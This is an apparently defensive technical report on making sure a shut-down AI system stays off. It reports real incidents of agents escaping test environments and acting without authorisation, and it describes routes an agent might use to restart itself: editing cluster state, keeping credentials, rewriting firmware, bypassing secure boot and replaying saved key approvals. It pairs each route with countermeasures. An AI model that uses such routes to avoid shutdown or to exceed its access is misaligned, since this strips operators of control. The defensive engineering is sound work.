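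Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contends that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. OpenAI made this assessment of its own safeguards after the incident, and they weren't in use where it happened.

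AISI had a smaller incident of its own the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and found that agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a single test. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The models in the self-replication tests and the OpenAI incident were running the whole time on computers that people had switched on, so neither case shows an unpowered system restarting. The incident is evidence, though, that agents can get into their developer's own infrastructure, where an AI company's cluster software and management networks are likely to be. An agent with that access could change a declared count or create a controller account before a shutdown, and one still running afterwards could order a start.

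### When the weights are also somewhere else

A locked breaker does not affect copies of the weights on other machines, and most of these copies exist for ordinary reasons. In the Kubernetes example, the weights were in shared storage so that any machine could load them. A large provider keeps copies at many sites, and The Indian Express (2026) notes that these facilities have backup systems designed to preserve their workloads in an outage. Other copies may include backups, files left on machines that once ran the model, and versions that engineers have compressed or trained further. Software that already has permission to read a stored copy can start it in minutes.

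A developer can't recall weights it has published. AISI makes this point about security weaknesses, which a developer can't patch in copies that other people host, and the same applies to shutdowns. An opinion piece in Gulf News recommends that any promise of a shutdown state its limits, because a provider can't control copies that others run. For an openly available model, an operator can aim only to keep a particular installation off. That may still be worthwhile, since the installation may have privately trained weights, stored memories and access to the company's systems that the public copies lack.

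For private weights, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep them in a data centre and monitoring it closely. It calls the task difficult because someone has to know about and monitor every running copy. Encrypting the weights would reduce the number of copies that need monitoring, because a stolen file would be useless without a key.

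### Closing the remote routes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed emergency stops in interim advice on AI agents after several of this year's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and says formal guidance will replace it. As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so they may also need controls that rapidly restrict its network access and disconnect it from the infrastructure that runs the model. These measures stop a running agent, but keeping it stopped also means dealing with the software and accounts that could start it again.

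The operator should change the declared state before cutting the power, because otherwise the cluster software may start a replacement elsewhere. This means setting the number of copies to zero at its source, which may be a repository, and then checking that no copies remain or reappear. The same applies to desired sizes in cloud services, power records in programs such as Ironic, queued jobs and any automatic restarts by power strips. If an emergency requires cutting the power first, the default settings in the earlier example leave about six minutes to change the number before Kubernetes creates a replacement.

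Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, under which staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An automatic shutdown program would also need permission to change the cluster's declared state, because if it only killed processes, the cluster manager would restart them.

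Next, the operator should revoke the credentials that could order a start. In assessing the damage an agent could do, the NCSC includes its credentials, such as API keys, SSH keys and sessions that are already logged in. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs and credentials that expire quickly. An operator who has followed this advice can cut off one agent without disrupting everything else. Some products automate this, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can block the credentials behind a single request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but a buyer would want to test that claim.

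Revocation is often incomplete. Management controllers commonly have local accounts that keep working after an administrator disables the user's account in the company directory. Kubernetes can't revoke an individual client certificate before it expires, so an administrator has to remove the permissions attached to it or replace the certificate authority that issued it. Revoking a credential also doesn't cancel orders that a system has already accepted. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that goes through after the agent that sent it has stopped, and a scheduled start could do the same. The organisation under attack may revoke credentials before anyone asks it to. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to.

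The third step is to isolate the management network, which protects against accounts the operator has missed and flaws nobody has reported. Controllers and power strips should have their own network, which only a few administrators' computers can reach. The NCSC generally advises denying agents network access by default and permitting only the connections they need, and the same rule suits this network. Unplugging the controller's cable may not disconnect it, because on some servers the controller can share the main network socket and switch to it automatically if its own connection fails. The operator should therefore try to reach the controller from an ordinary machine on each network the server is attached to.

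An isolated controller keeps running, and altered firmware on it could start the server without an outside command. If the AI system had administrator rights, or the controller had a serious unpatched flaw, the operator should cut the power upstream of the controller by putting the server into mechanical off and locking its supply. Switching off an outlet on a networked strip isn't enough. Cloud customers can't do this, so they have to delete the virtual machines and rely on the provider's controls.

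The last task, accounting for copies, usually takes longest, so someone should start on it while others deal with the power. The search should cover shared storage, backups, the local disks of every machine that ran the model, other cloud accounts and any outside party that received the weights. Comparing file hashes will find exact copies quickly but miss compressed or retrained versions, so the operator also needs to look for large files and for programs that serve models.

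Network records can show whether weights left the site. The 54-gigabyte model from the replication tests would take about seven minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a transfer of that size should stand out on a network that normally sends out little data. An agent could make it less obvious by sending the file in pieces over several weeks, so the records need to cover the whole period in which the system could read its own weights. If they don't, the operator can't rule out a copy and should tell whoever is relying on the shutdown.

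## Protecting the firmware that starts the machine

Most of the settings that keep a machine in soft off depend on its firmware. At each start, the firmware sets which signals can wake the machine later and what the machine will do when mains power returns. Any check that the machine has permission to start also runs in the firmware or after it. Someone who can rewrite the firmware can therefore re-enable the wake sources, make the settings menu show them as disabled, and remove the permission check.

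Such a change also survives most clean-ups. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* notes that neither reinstalling the operating system nor replacing the hard drive removes malicious code from firmware. The risk after a shutdown depends on whether an administrator's account on the running machine was enough to rewrite the firmware.

### How a machine protects its firmware

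Firmware verification has to begin with something that nobody can change. Many processors contain a small amount of start-up code in read-only memory, which the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. This code verifies the firmware using a public key that the manufacturer records in fuses, tiny links in the chip that an electric current permanently alters.

Fuses take up space, so they usually hold only a 256-bit hash of the key, *h* = H(*pk*), while the full key is stored in the flash chip beside the firmware. At power-on, the processor hashes the stored key and compares the result with *h*. If they match, it runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) to check the signature, *s*, on the first block of firmware, *m*. Replacing the key changes its hash, and an attacker who replaces the firmware has no valid signature for it. Intel calls its version Boot Guard. The computer's manufacturer decides whether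 to use it, so one machine may have this protection while another with the same processor does not.

Some servers give this job to a separate root-of-trust chip. It receives power first and holds the main processor in reset while it verifies the contents of the flash chip. Some of these chips also block unauthorised writes to the flash chip while the server is running. But the root-of-trust chip has its own firmware, which can also be faulty. One of the Supermicro flaws described earlier defeated the check on boards with a hardware root of trust.

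Manufacturers need to fix firmware after they sell a machine, so most machines accept updates. The installed firmware checks the signature on a new image before writing it to the flash chip. This stops an administrator from installing home-made firmware through the normal update process, but not from running a program that writes to the chip directly.

Early in each start, the firmware sets lock bits in the chipset that block writes to the flash chip until the next reset. Because software has to set these bits every time, the chip is unprotected if the manufacturer omitted the step or an attacker's code runs before it.

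A write-protect pin is an electrical contact on the flash chip. While the board holds it at the protecting voltage, the chip rejects changes to its protected region whatever the processor sends, so the protection doesn't rely on the start-up code. If a screw or jumper sets that voltage, only a person at the machine can change it.

### Software locks and physical locks

Google's Chromebooks use both kinds of lock. Chromium is the open-source project behind their operating system, and its design document *Firmware Boot and Recovery* requires the first piece of boot code to be in memory that nobody can write to once the machine is in use. That code verifies the next piece before running it. Google can still update the rest of the firmware remotely.

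The read-only memory is part of an ordinary flash chip. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* explains that registers in the chip mark the protected region, and that software normally cannot change those registers while the write-protect pin is active. Anyone relying on this arrangement should check both the pin and the registers, because an administrator's program could clear the registers if the pin were released, and the pin has no region to protect if the registers were never set.

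| | Lock bits set by firmware | Write-protect pin set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| What applies the lock | Start-up code, at every start | A screw, jumper or switch, once |
| What can release it | Code that runs before the lock is in place | A person at the machine |
| What an AI system with administrator rights can do | Rewrite the firmware if the bits are unset or flawed | Nothing to the protected region |
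| Remote repair | Possible through signed updates | Impossible for the protected region |

Older Chromebooks had a screw that controlled the write-protect pin. In newer ones, a separate security chip controls it, and Chromium's *Write protection* says that disabling the protection still takes a long time and requires someone to be physically present. Unlike with a screw, the owner can also configure the chip so that nobody else can disable the protection. But the chip runs firmware written by Google, and a flaw in that firmware could in principle disable the protection without anyone touching the machine.

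A laptop reaches mechanical off only when its battery is out, but on many of these machines, disconnecting the battery may also disable write protection. If someone later starts the machine from the mains with the battery still disconnected, the firmware may be unlocked, so the battery should go back in before the first start. One write-protect signal can also protect several chips, and the Chromium project warns that disabling it unlocks everything connected to it.

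Server buyers have less choice. Some boards have a write-protect jumper, but others offer only lock bits or a root-of-trust chip, so buyers need to ask which a board has before they order.

### Protect, detect and recover

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives buyers a checklist of three duties: protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them quickly and securely.

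Protection covers more than the main firmware. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary of the guidelines, lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors among the parts whose firmware needs it. An AI server can easily contain a dozen such parts. The operator should ask whether an administrator's account on the server could have rewritten the firmware of each one.

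Firmware has to be checked for alterations before it runs, because altered code that is already running can falsify the result. Boot Guard and root-of-trust chips perform this check on the main firmware. On a machine without them, a technician can connect an external reader to the flash chip and compare the code stored there with the manufacturer's image.

Recovery means restoring an authentic copy of the firmware. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to one widely used body of firmware code, presents it as a defence against attacks that leave a machine permanently unable to start. If an AI system is supposed to stay off, it is acceptable for its machine to fail the check and not start. Automatic recovery is also acceptable if the restored copy still contains the permission check and has no known flaws. The recovery process should keep a record of what it replaced as evidence.

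Suppliers' labels are easy to misread. Under AMI's definitions, a "protected" platform may be unable to repair itself fully, while a "recoverable" one can detect and repair damage without necessarily preventing it. Only "resilient" means that the critical parts meet all the guidelines.

### What secure boot accepts and refuses

Once the firmware is running, secure boot extends the checks to the software it loads. UEFI, the standard that most PC and server firmware follows, defines an accepted list (db) and a revoked list (dbx). Both lists contain certificates and hashes, according to the security company ESET. The firmware starts a boot program only if the accepted list covers it and the revoked list does not.

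A chain of keys controls who can change the lists. The hardware manufacturer usually owns the platform key at the top, which authorises key enrolment keys. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, anyone with an enrolment key can update both lists. Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates in the accepted list, including one for software from other companies. Linux distributions use that certificate through a shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs once and that verifies the distribution's own software.

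Secure boot checks the signatures on a machine's startup software, but it doesn't check whether anyone wanted the machine on. A server with working secure boot will therefore start its usual operating system, and then its usual model, whenever power reaches the processor. Secure boot can, however, protect software that checks for permission to start.

Old software causes the most trouble because a boot loader with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so an attacker can replace the repaired version with the old one. Preventing this is called rollback protection. Microsoft originally did it by adding the hash of each bad program to the revoked list, but space on that list is limited. The 2020 BootHole flaw required adding 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. This brought the list to almost 15 kilobytes, so two more revocations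 of that size would have overflowed it.

Blocking vulnerable boot software by version number takes far less space than listing every vulnerable build. Under Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), each component carries a generation number that rises when a security fix ships, and the machine stores the lowest number it will accept. If the minimum for a boot loader is 4, the machine rejects generations 1 to 3, however many builds exist. Microsoft has a similar scheme for Windows. Firmware can protect its own updates in the same way by keeping the minimum version in fuses or in a security chip, where an update cannot lower it.

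The shim, rather than the firmware, enforces SBAT. Shims older than version 15.3 don't support it, so an attacker who can substitute one avoids the version check unless the revocation list blocks that shim.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's original secure boot certificates date from 2011 and expired in 2026. Windows Latest (2026) lists the expiry dates as 24 June for the key that signs changes to the lists, 27 June for the certificate covering other companies' software, and 19 October for the one covering Windows. Microsoft had been distributing replacements since 2024, but a significant number of machines still lacked them after the June deadline.

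Those machines kept working. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said in February that they would start normally, and on 14 July the company repeated this and said it would keep installing the new certificates for months. Fakti's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* gives the same account of the October expiry. The main loss for a machine without the new certificates is future protection, because it enters what Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) calls a "degraded security state", in which it receives no new fixes for the early start-up process.

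Firmware doesn't check a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a signature, so a flawed boot loader that Microsoft signed in 2013 still starts unless someone has revoked it. An operator therefore can't rely on expiry to keep a machine from starting.

A machine locked in mechanical off since May 2026 will have an outdated revocation list when it is turned back on. It will still accept boot loaders that Microsoft revoked in June, and it will need the new certificates before it can accept later revocations. Someone should install the updated list and the certificates before reconnecting the network.

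### How the protections have failed

An AI system with administrator rights could have attempted most of the known attacks on boot security before its shutdown.

| Case | Made public | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | September 2018 | Administrator | Rewrite the firmware and set the lock bits |
| BootHole | July 2020 | Administrator | New boot loaders, then revocation of old ones |
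| BlackLotus | March 2023 | Administrator | Revocation of old Windows boot loaders, in stages |
| LogoFAIL | December 2023 | Administrator | New firmware from each manufacturer |
| PKfail | July 2024 | Administrator | New firmware with a new platform key |
| CVE-2025-3052 | June 2025 | Administrator | Revocation of 14 programs |
| Old shims | June 2026 | Administrator | Revocation of 11 shims |
| U-Boot flaws | July 2026 | Physical or privileged access | Patches, then new firmware from each manufacturer |
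| EDK II network flaw | October 2026 | Network access during a network boot | New firmware from each manufacturer |

In 2018, ESET found LoJax, the first malicious UEFI firmware that researchers had caught in a real attack. Its installation tool checked whether the firmware had locked its flash chip. If the lock bits were unset, the tool wrote a malicious module into the chip. It could also bypass an older, weaker lock. Each time the computer started, the module reinstalled the attackers' software in Windows. Manufacturers can prevent such writes by setting the current lock bits correctly or by using a write-protect pin.

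Attackers can bypass secure boot by exploiting flaws in signed boot software. BootHole was a flaw in how GRUB 2, the boot loader that most Linux systems use, handled its configuration file. The file carried no signature, so someone with administrator access could alter it to run unsigned code. BlackLotus, a malicious program sold by criminals, exploited a flaw in an old Windows boot loader. Microsoft had fixed the flaw but had not revoked the vulnerable version, so the attack worked on fully updated machines. In 2025 Binarly found a flaw (CVE-2025-3052) in a signed firmware update tool that allowed an attacker to turn secure boot off.

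The 2026 case required no new flaw. ESET found 11 shims, all at version 0.9 or below, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. Each accepted other old programs, from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred, many with well-known faults. An attacker could copy a shim and a matching boot loader onto any machine that trusted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, whatever operating system it ran. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8863* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, says the attacker needs administrator privileges or the ability to modify the boot process. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June, 16 weeks after ESET's report.

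Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) quotes the verdict that secure boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* quotes HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, calling the case "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model" because there are so many signed programs that only Microsoft knows about. His criticism applies more to the default accepted list than to signature checking itself. The owner of a single AI server can replace the default keys with their own and accept only the software that server needs. This change needs testing first, because some graphics and network cards contain start-up code that relies on Microsoft's certificate.

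**Leaked and test keys.** In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a sample platform key from AMI that was labeled as not to be trusted. Someone had also published the private half of one such key, which an administrator on an affected machine could use to rewrite the accepted list and make secure boot approve anything. Repairing this flaw, known as PKfail, required a firmware update for each model. A 2023 leak from the manufacturer MSI was harder to repair because it included private keys for Boot Guard, and the matching hashes are stored in fuses that no update can change.

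**Flaws in code that runs before the check.** Many machines display the manufacturer's logo as they start, and on many of them an administrator could replace the logo image. LogoFAIL was a group of flaws in the firmware code that reads this image. The firmware read it before secure boot checked anything, so an attacker could use a malicious image to exploit the flaws and take control first. Boot Guard didn't prevent this on machines where its signature didn't cover the logo.

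Binarly found the same weakness in U-Boot, which starts routers, cameras and many management controllers. According to The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026), all six flaws are in code that reads a software image before verifying its signature. Four can only crash the device, while the other two may let an attacker run code. Most of the faulty code dates from 2013. The project accepted patches in June, too late for its July release, so manufacturers had to add them by hand or wait until October.

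### AI systems that find boot flaws

People have begun using AI to search this code for flaws. In 2025 Microsoft reported 20 flaws in three boot loaders: 11 in GRUB 2, four in U-Boot and five in Barebox, which is also common in embedded devices. Its researchers used conventional testing tools, manual review and Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant. They asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in one part of GRUB 2. One was a real vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was not exploitable.

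That flaw was an integer overflow, in which a number grows past the largest value its storage can hold and wraps round to zero. Elsewhere, GRUB 2 had a similar flaw when it read a length from a disk, added one, and reserved that much memory. If the length was the largest possible, the sum wrapped round to zero, so GRUB 2 reserved no memory and then wrote data over whatever came next. The researchers found the same pattern in other files and then in the other boot loaders, which shared code with GRUB 2. Microsoft estimates that Copilot saved about a week of work. Project maintainers released fixes in February 2025. Attackers could use the GRUB 2 flaws to bypass secure boot, but would most likely need physical access to exploit those in U-Boot and Barebox.

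A more serious flaw came to light in 2026 in EDK II, the open-source code on which most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found this critical flaw in the network-boot code. Google's system found it in May. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone and also wrote a repair, which the company's researchers checked. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, and earlier research that exposed nine other flaws in the same package had missed it.

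The attacker needs no password but must reach the machine over the network while it is loading its operating system from the network. Crashing the machine is easy, but running code on it also requires knowing the exact firmware build. In Google's laboratory test, a machine with secure boot still enabled started an unsigned operating system. A running AI agent on the same network could attempt this when someone restarts a server, unless network boot is disabled.

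Repairs depend on each manufacturer. TechRadar reports that the researchers had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027, but AMI published a fix that revealed it, and the EDK II project then issued a public advisory in October. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* says HPE and Supermicro have released updates for several models. The package had been without a designated maintainer since 2023.

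Searches of this kind are now cheap. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a system that researchers at the security company Forescout built around generally available Claude models. They confirmed 99 flaws in ten pieces of networking software for embedded devices, 66 of them previously unknown. The search took about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of checking, and the models cost at most about $2,300, not counting the work of building the system. But the system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show the code is free of flaws.

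When other AI systems can find firmware flaws, an assessment of the firmware stays reliable for less time, which matters for an AI system that has to stay off for a long time. Even if a machine was fully up to date at shutdown, other AI systems may be able to find several flaws in its firmware by the time it restarts six months later, so someone should check for new firmware before the restart.

### The cost of firmware that nobody can change remotely

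A physical lock makes that update slower. If the EDK II flaw is in a write-protected region, a technician has to visit each machine, release the lock, install the new firmware and restore the lock. At 15 minutes per machine, 1,000 servers would take 250 hours. A mistake is also harder to fix. According to Chromium, a Chromebook with a corrupted read-only region needs an external programmer to recover it.

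Permanent code can't be repaired. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the read-only boot code of several generations of iPhone. Exploiting it requires a cable connection to the phone, but Apple could fix it only in new chips. The fused keys that leaked from MSI present the same problem.

Designers keep the unchangeable part of the firmware small. Chromebooks limit it to the code needed to verify the next stage and allow signed updates to everything else. The small part has less room for flaws, and the larger part can be repaired remotely. This design protects a permission check only if the check is in the locked part or the locked part verifies the code that contains it. Someone who obtains the signing key could still change the larger part, which also needs rollback protection to prevent the installation of old signed versions.

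For a machine in mechanical off, a physical lock adds almost no work, because someone has to be on site to restore the power anyway. That person can release the write protection, install current firmware from a trusted source and lock the chip again before the model's disks go back in. A company that updates thousands of working servers every month has more reason to use signed updates and a root-of-trust chip, and to keep physical locks for the few machines whose unauthorised start would do serious harm.

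## Requiring permission before the system will run

Even on a server with sound firmware, secure boot will start the company's own model whether or not anyone wants it running. Boot authorisation prevents this by requiring someone outside the machine to approve each start.

A designer can require permission with code that halts the start-up unless it finds a valid approval, but rewriting that code can remove the check. The designer can instead withhold something the system needs, such as the key to its encrypted weights. Rewriting the start-up code doesn't help then, because nobody knows a practical way to break a good modern cipher without the key.

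| Design | Result of an unapproved start | Available now |
|---|---|---|
| Key sealed inside the machine, no PIN | The model runs | Yes |
| Key sealed inside the machine, with a PIN | The machine stops at a PIN prompt | Yes |
| Key on a server that answers automatically | The model runs if the machine can reach the server | Yes |
| Key on a server where a person approves each request | The operating system may start, but the weights stay encrypted | Yes |
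| Operating licence built into the AI chip | The computer starts, but its AI chips do no useful work | No |

### Encrypted weights with the key inside the machine

A model's weights need to be decrypted only while the model is running, so they can stay encrypted on the server's disk until then. A trusted platform module (TPM) often holds the decryption key. This security chip also records which software the machine has started.

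Engineers call this recording measurement. Each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's registers. It can only extend them:

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old) ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the hash of the next piece of code, ‖ joins two strings, and H is the hash function. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. After three pieces of code, it holds H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃). Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, gives a different result, and nobody knows how to choose later hashes that would restore the expected value. As with firmware verification, the scheme depends on the first code to run, because attackers who can alter that code can make it report the hashes of the original software.

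Sealing ties a key to this record. An administrator gives the TPM the key and the required register values, and the TPM releases the key only when its registers hold those values. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot get the key, and neither can someone who starts the server with different software.

A sealed key doesn't stop the server from unlocking itself, though. Suppose a server loses power and its firmware is set to start it when power returns. Its software hasn't changed, so the registers reach the expected values and the TPM releases the key. The model is running a few minutes later, with nobody present. Automatic unlocking is convenient for ordinary computers, and BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, commonly works this way.

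Administrators can prevent this by adding a PIN, which the TPM requires before it releases the key. The TPM also limits the number of guesses. But the PIN is the same at every start, so anyone who learns it can reuse it. An administrator at another site would have to type it through the management controller's remote console, where tampered controller firmware could record it.

Sealing also complicates maintenance, because a legitimate firmware update can change the measurements and cause the TPM to withhold the key. Companies therefore keep a recovery key that unlocks the disk without the TPM. On a running Windows machine, an administrator can display this key. They can also suspend the protection, which leaves a usable key on the disk until someone turns protection back on. An AI agent with administrator rights could have done either before the shutdown.

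With ordinary disk encryption, the key is in the machine's memory the whole time the model is running, so an agent with full control of the machine could copy it. After shutdown, the operator should therefore assume the key is compromised, re-encrypt the weights under a new key on a clean computer, and erase the old disks.

### Fetching the key from another machine

If the key that decrypts the weights is stored on a separate server, the machine must request it at every start. The operator can then keep the weights encrypted by setting that server to deny the request, without touching the machine.

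The key server first verifies the requesting machine through remote attestation. It sends the machine a nonce so that the machine can't reuse an old report. The machine's TPM signs the nonce and its own register values with a private key that stays inside the chip, and the key server checks the signature and the values.

Many key servers reply automatically. Tang, an open-source program that Red Hat supports, helps any machine that can reach it over the network unlock its disk. A room full of servers can then recover from a power cut without anyone typing passwords, while a stolen disk stays locked once it is off that network. Cloud providers offer services that release a key to any machine whose attestation satisfies a written policy. On the Saturday when the power came back, either kind of service would have unlocked the weights without anyone's approval.

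To provide boot authorisation, the key server has to hold each request until a person approves it. The approver should see which machine sent the request, what software it has started and which weights it requested. Servers start infrequently enough for this to be practical. If 100 servers each restart once a month, the approvers will get three or four requests a day. However, a server that crashes at 03:00 stays down until someone approves the request.

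A company can reduce that burden by letting most servers unlock automatically and requiring manual approval only for the one that must stay off. The list of servers that need approval must be protected as well as the keys are. If the AI system's old administrator account could edit the list, the system could have set its own server back to unlocking automatically before the shutdown.

### Why an approval must work only once

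Even when a person approves every request, a badly designed reply from the key server can be reused. For example, if the server encrypts its reply to a permanent key in server 12's TPM, only that TPM can decrypt it, but it can decrypt a saved copy later without a new approval.

- **March:** A person approves a start. An agent running on server 12 saves the encrypted reply and changes a start-up script to use it.
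- **June:** The operator shuts the server down and tells the key server to refuse all further requests.
- **July:** An electrician restores the power. The script gives the TPM the reply from March, the TPM decrypts it, and the model starts. The key server has no record of a request.

The reply in this example was genuine, but nothing tied it to the start in March. The designer can fix this by having server 12 create a new key pair for each start and keep the private key only in memory. The key server encrypts its reply with the public key, which also serves as a nonce. When the power goes off, the private key is lost and the March reply can no longer be decrypted.

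An expiry date or a counter can also prevent replay. An expiry date is simple, but it relies on the machine's clock, which an administrator can set back. With a counter, the machine accepts only approvals numbered higher than the last one, but it must store that number through a power cut and prevent anyone from lowering it. A nonce doesn't need this storage, but it requires a message to the approver and back at every start.

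*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working prototype of a gate, built in programmable hardware, between a processor and a small AI accelerator. A separate board approves each job and numbers it. The gate checks the complete job, accepts it only if its number is higher than any used before, marks that number as used, and then starts the accelerator. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones.

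The gate's counter returns to zero whenever the hardware resets. Trusted software therefore has to load a new secret key at each restart, which makes all earlier approvals invalid. El-Hadedy tested this by resubmitting a job captured before a restart, and the gate rejected it. If someone reloaded the old key, the gate would accept the old jobs.

The prototype also shows why a single approval should cover everything. In a software model, El-Hadedy mixed the instructions of two approved jobs and checked each instruction separately. In 8,000 of 11,000 attempts, the accelerator started with a combination that nobody had approved. When the whole job was checked together, no unapproved combination started. A boot approval has the same weakness if one signature covers the software and another covers the weights, because someone could combine approved software with approved weights that were never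 meant to run on it. The approver should sign the machine's identity, both hashes and the nonce together.

The gate fixes the memory addresses that the accelerator reads, but not the data stored there, so someone could put different weights at an approved address. Its protection also relies on trusted control of its key, reset and configuration, and it isn't designed to resist physical attacks.

### Operating licences in the chip

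Encryption protects one model's weights, but anyone with an unencrypted copy can run the model on any suitable hardware. An operating licence restricts the hardware instead, so the chip needs a signed, limited approval to compute, whichever model it is running.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It is a proposal, and nobody has built such a chip. Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Every block works independently:

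1. At power-on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block verifies the licence with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
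5. The block subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops the part of the chip it controls.

Each security block would control a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data across it. If only some of the blocks were working, the chip's results would be wrong. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

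The circuit that verifies signatures takes up most of a block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings the whole block to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie also calculates the chance that a new nonce matches one that already has a licence. If authorisers had issued 36 trillion licences, the chance would be about 1 in 10²⁵. That total fits a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years. (His own working uses 1,000 blocks, which gives a tenth as many licences, but the risk is negligible either way.)

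The blocks store only a public key, so reading out the whole chip wouldn't let anyone forge a licence. An AI system couldn't obtain a licence before it was powered down, because the nonce doesn't exist until the power returns.

This last protection is weaker in one of Petrie's variants. Random number generators are hard to verify, so he suggests that some blocks build their nonces from a permanent block number and a counter. Those nonces are unique but predictable, so someone could work out the next 20 and request licences for them while the authoriser was still willing to sign. An authoriser using this variant would have to refuse requests that arrive too early.

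Petrie's other variants guard against a failure of the cryptography. Some blocks could share a secret key with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures. Others could use no cryptography and require 50 randomly chosen bits from a stored 10,000-bit secret. An eavesdropper who had intercepted 100 licences might know half the secret and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second.

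### Licences in firmware and in sealed enclosures

An earlier design, proposed by Petrie (2024) in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would add licences to existing AI chips through a firmware update. In this form of offline licensing, the chip checks a signed licence file itself and doesn't need a permanent connection to the authoriser. Each file identifies one chip and includes a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The proposal's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

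The firmware rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than the last one used. It has to store that number where nobody can change it, such as in the chip's fuses, but these may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each weekly licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years.

The firmware design is less suitable for keeping a system off, because the chip can store several unused licences and looks for one when it powers up. A server with three stored licences could run for about three weeks after the authoriser stopped issuing them, even if someone cut the power in between. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that authorisers demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. For chips without secure storage, he describes a version in which the chip sends a new request containing random data at every start. This version meets the definition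 of boot authorisation, as long as the authoriser doesn't sign every request automatically.

Licensing also needs a way to measure use and a penalty for when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clock cycles, energy and data transfers as things a chip could count, and suggests counting several so that comparing them would reveal tampering with one. In one proposal from RAND, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. That would make training a large model impractical, but a small model might still run at a usable speed, so a system that has to stay off needs a complete stop.

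*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which puts enforcement in a separate processor. This guarantee processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and handles everything that goes in or out. It could control both the hardware and the model by requiring an operating licence and encrypting the model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only chosen devices could decrypt them. If someone opened the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the keys.

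*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the two approaches. Thousands of blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed across the surface of the chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who defeats its one processor defeats the whole scheme. Passing all the chip's data through that processor may also slow the chip down, though nobody has published figures for this.

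### What exists so far

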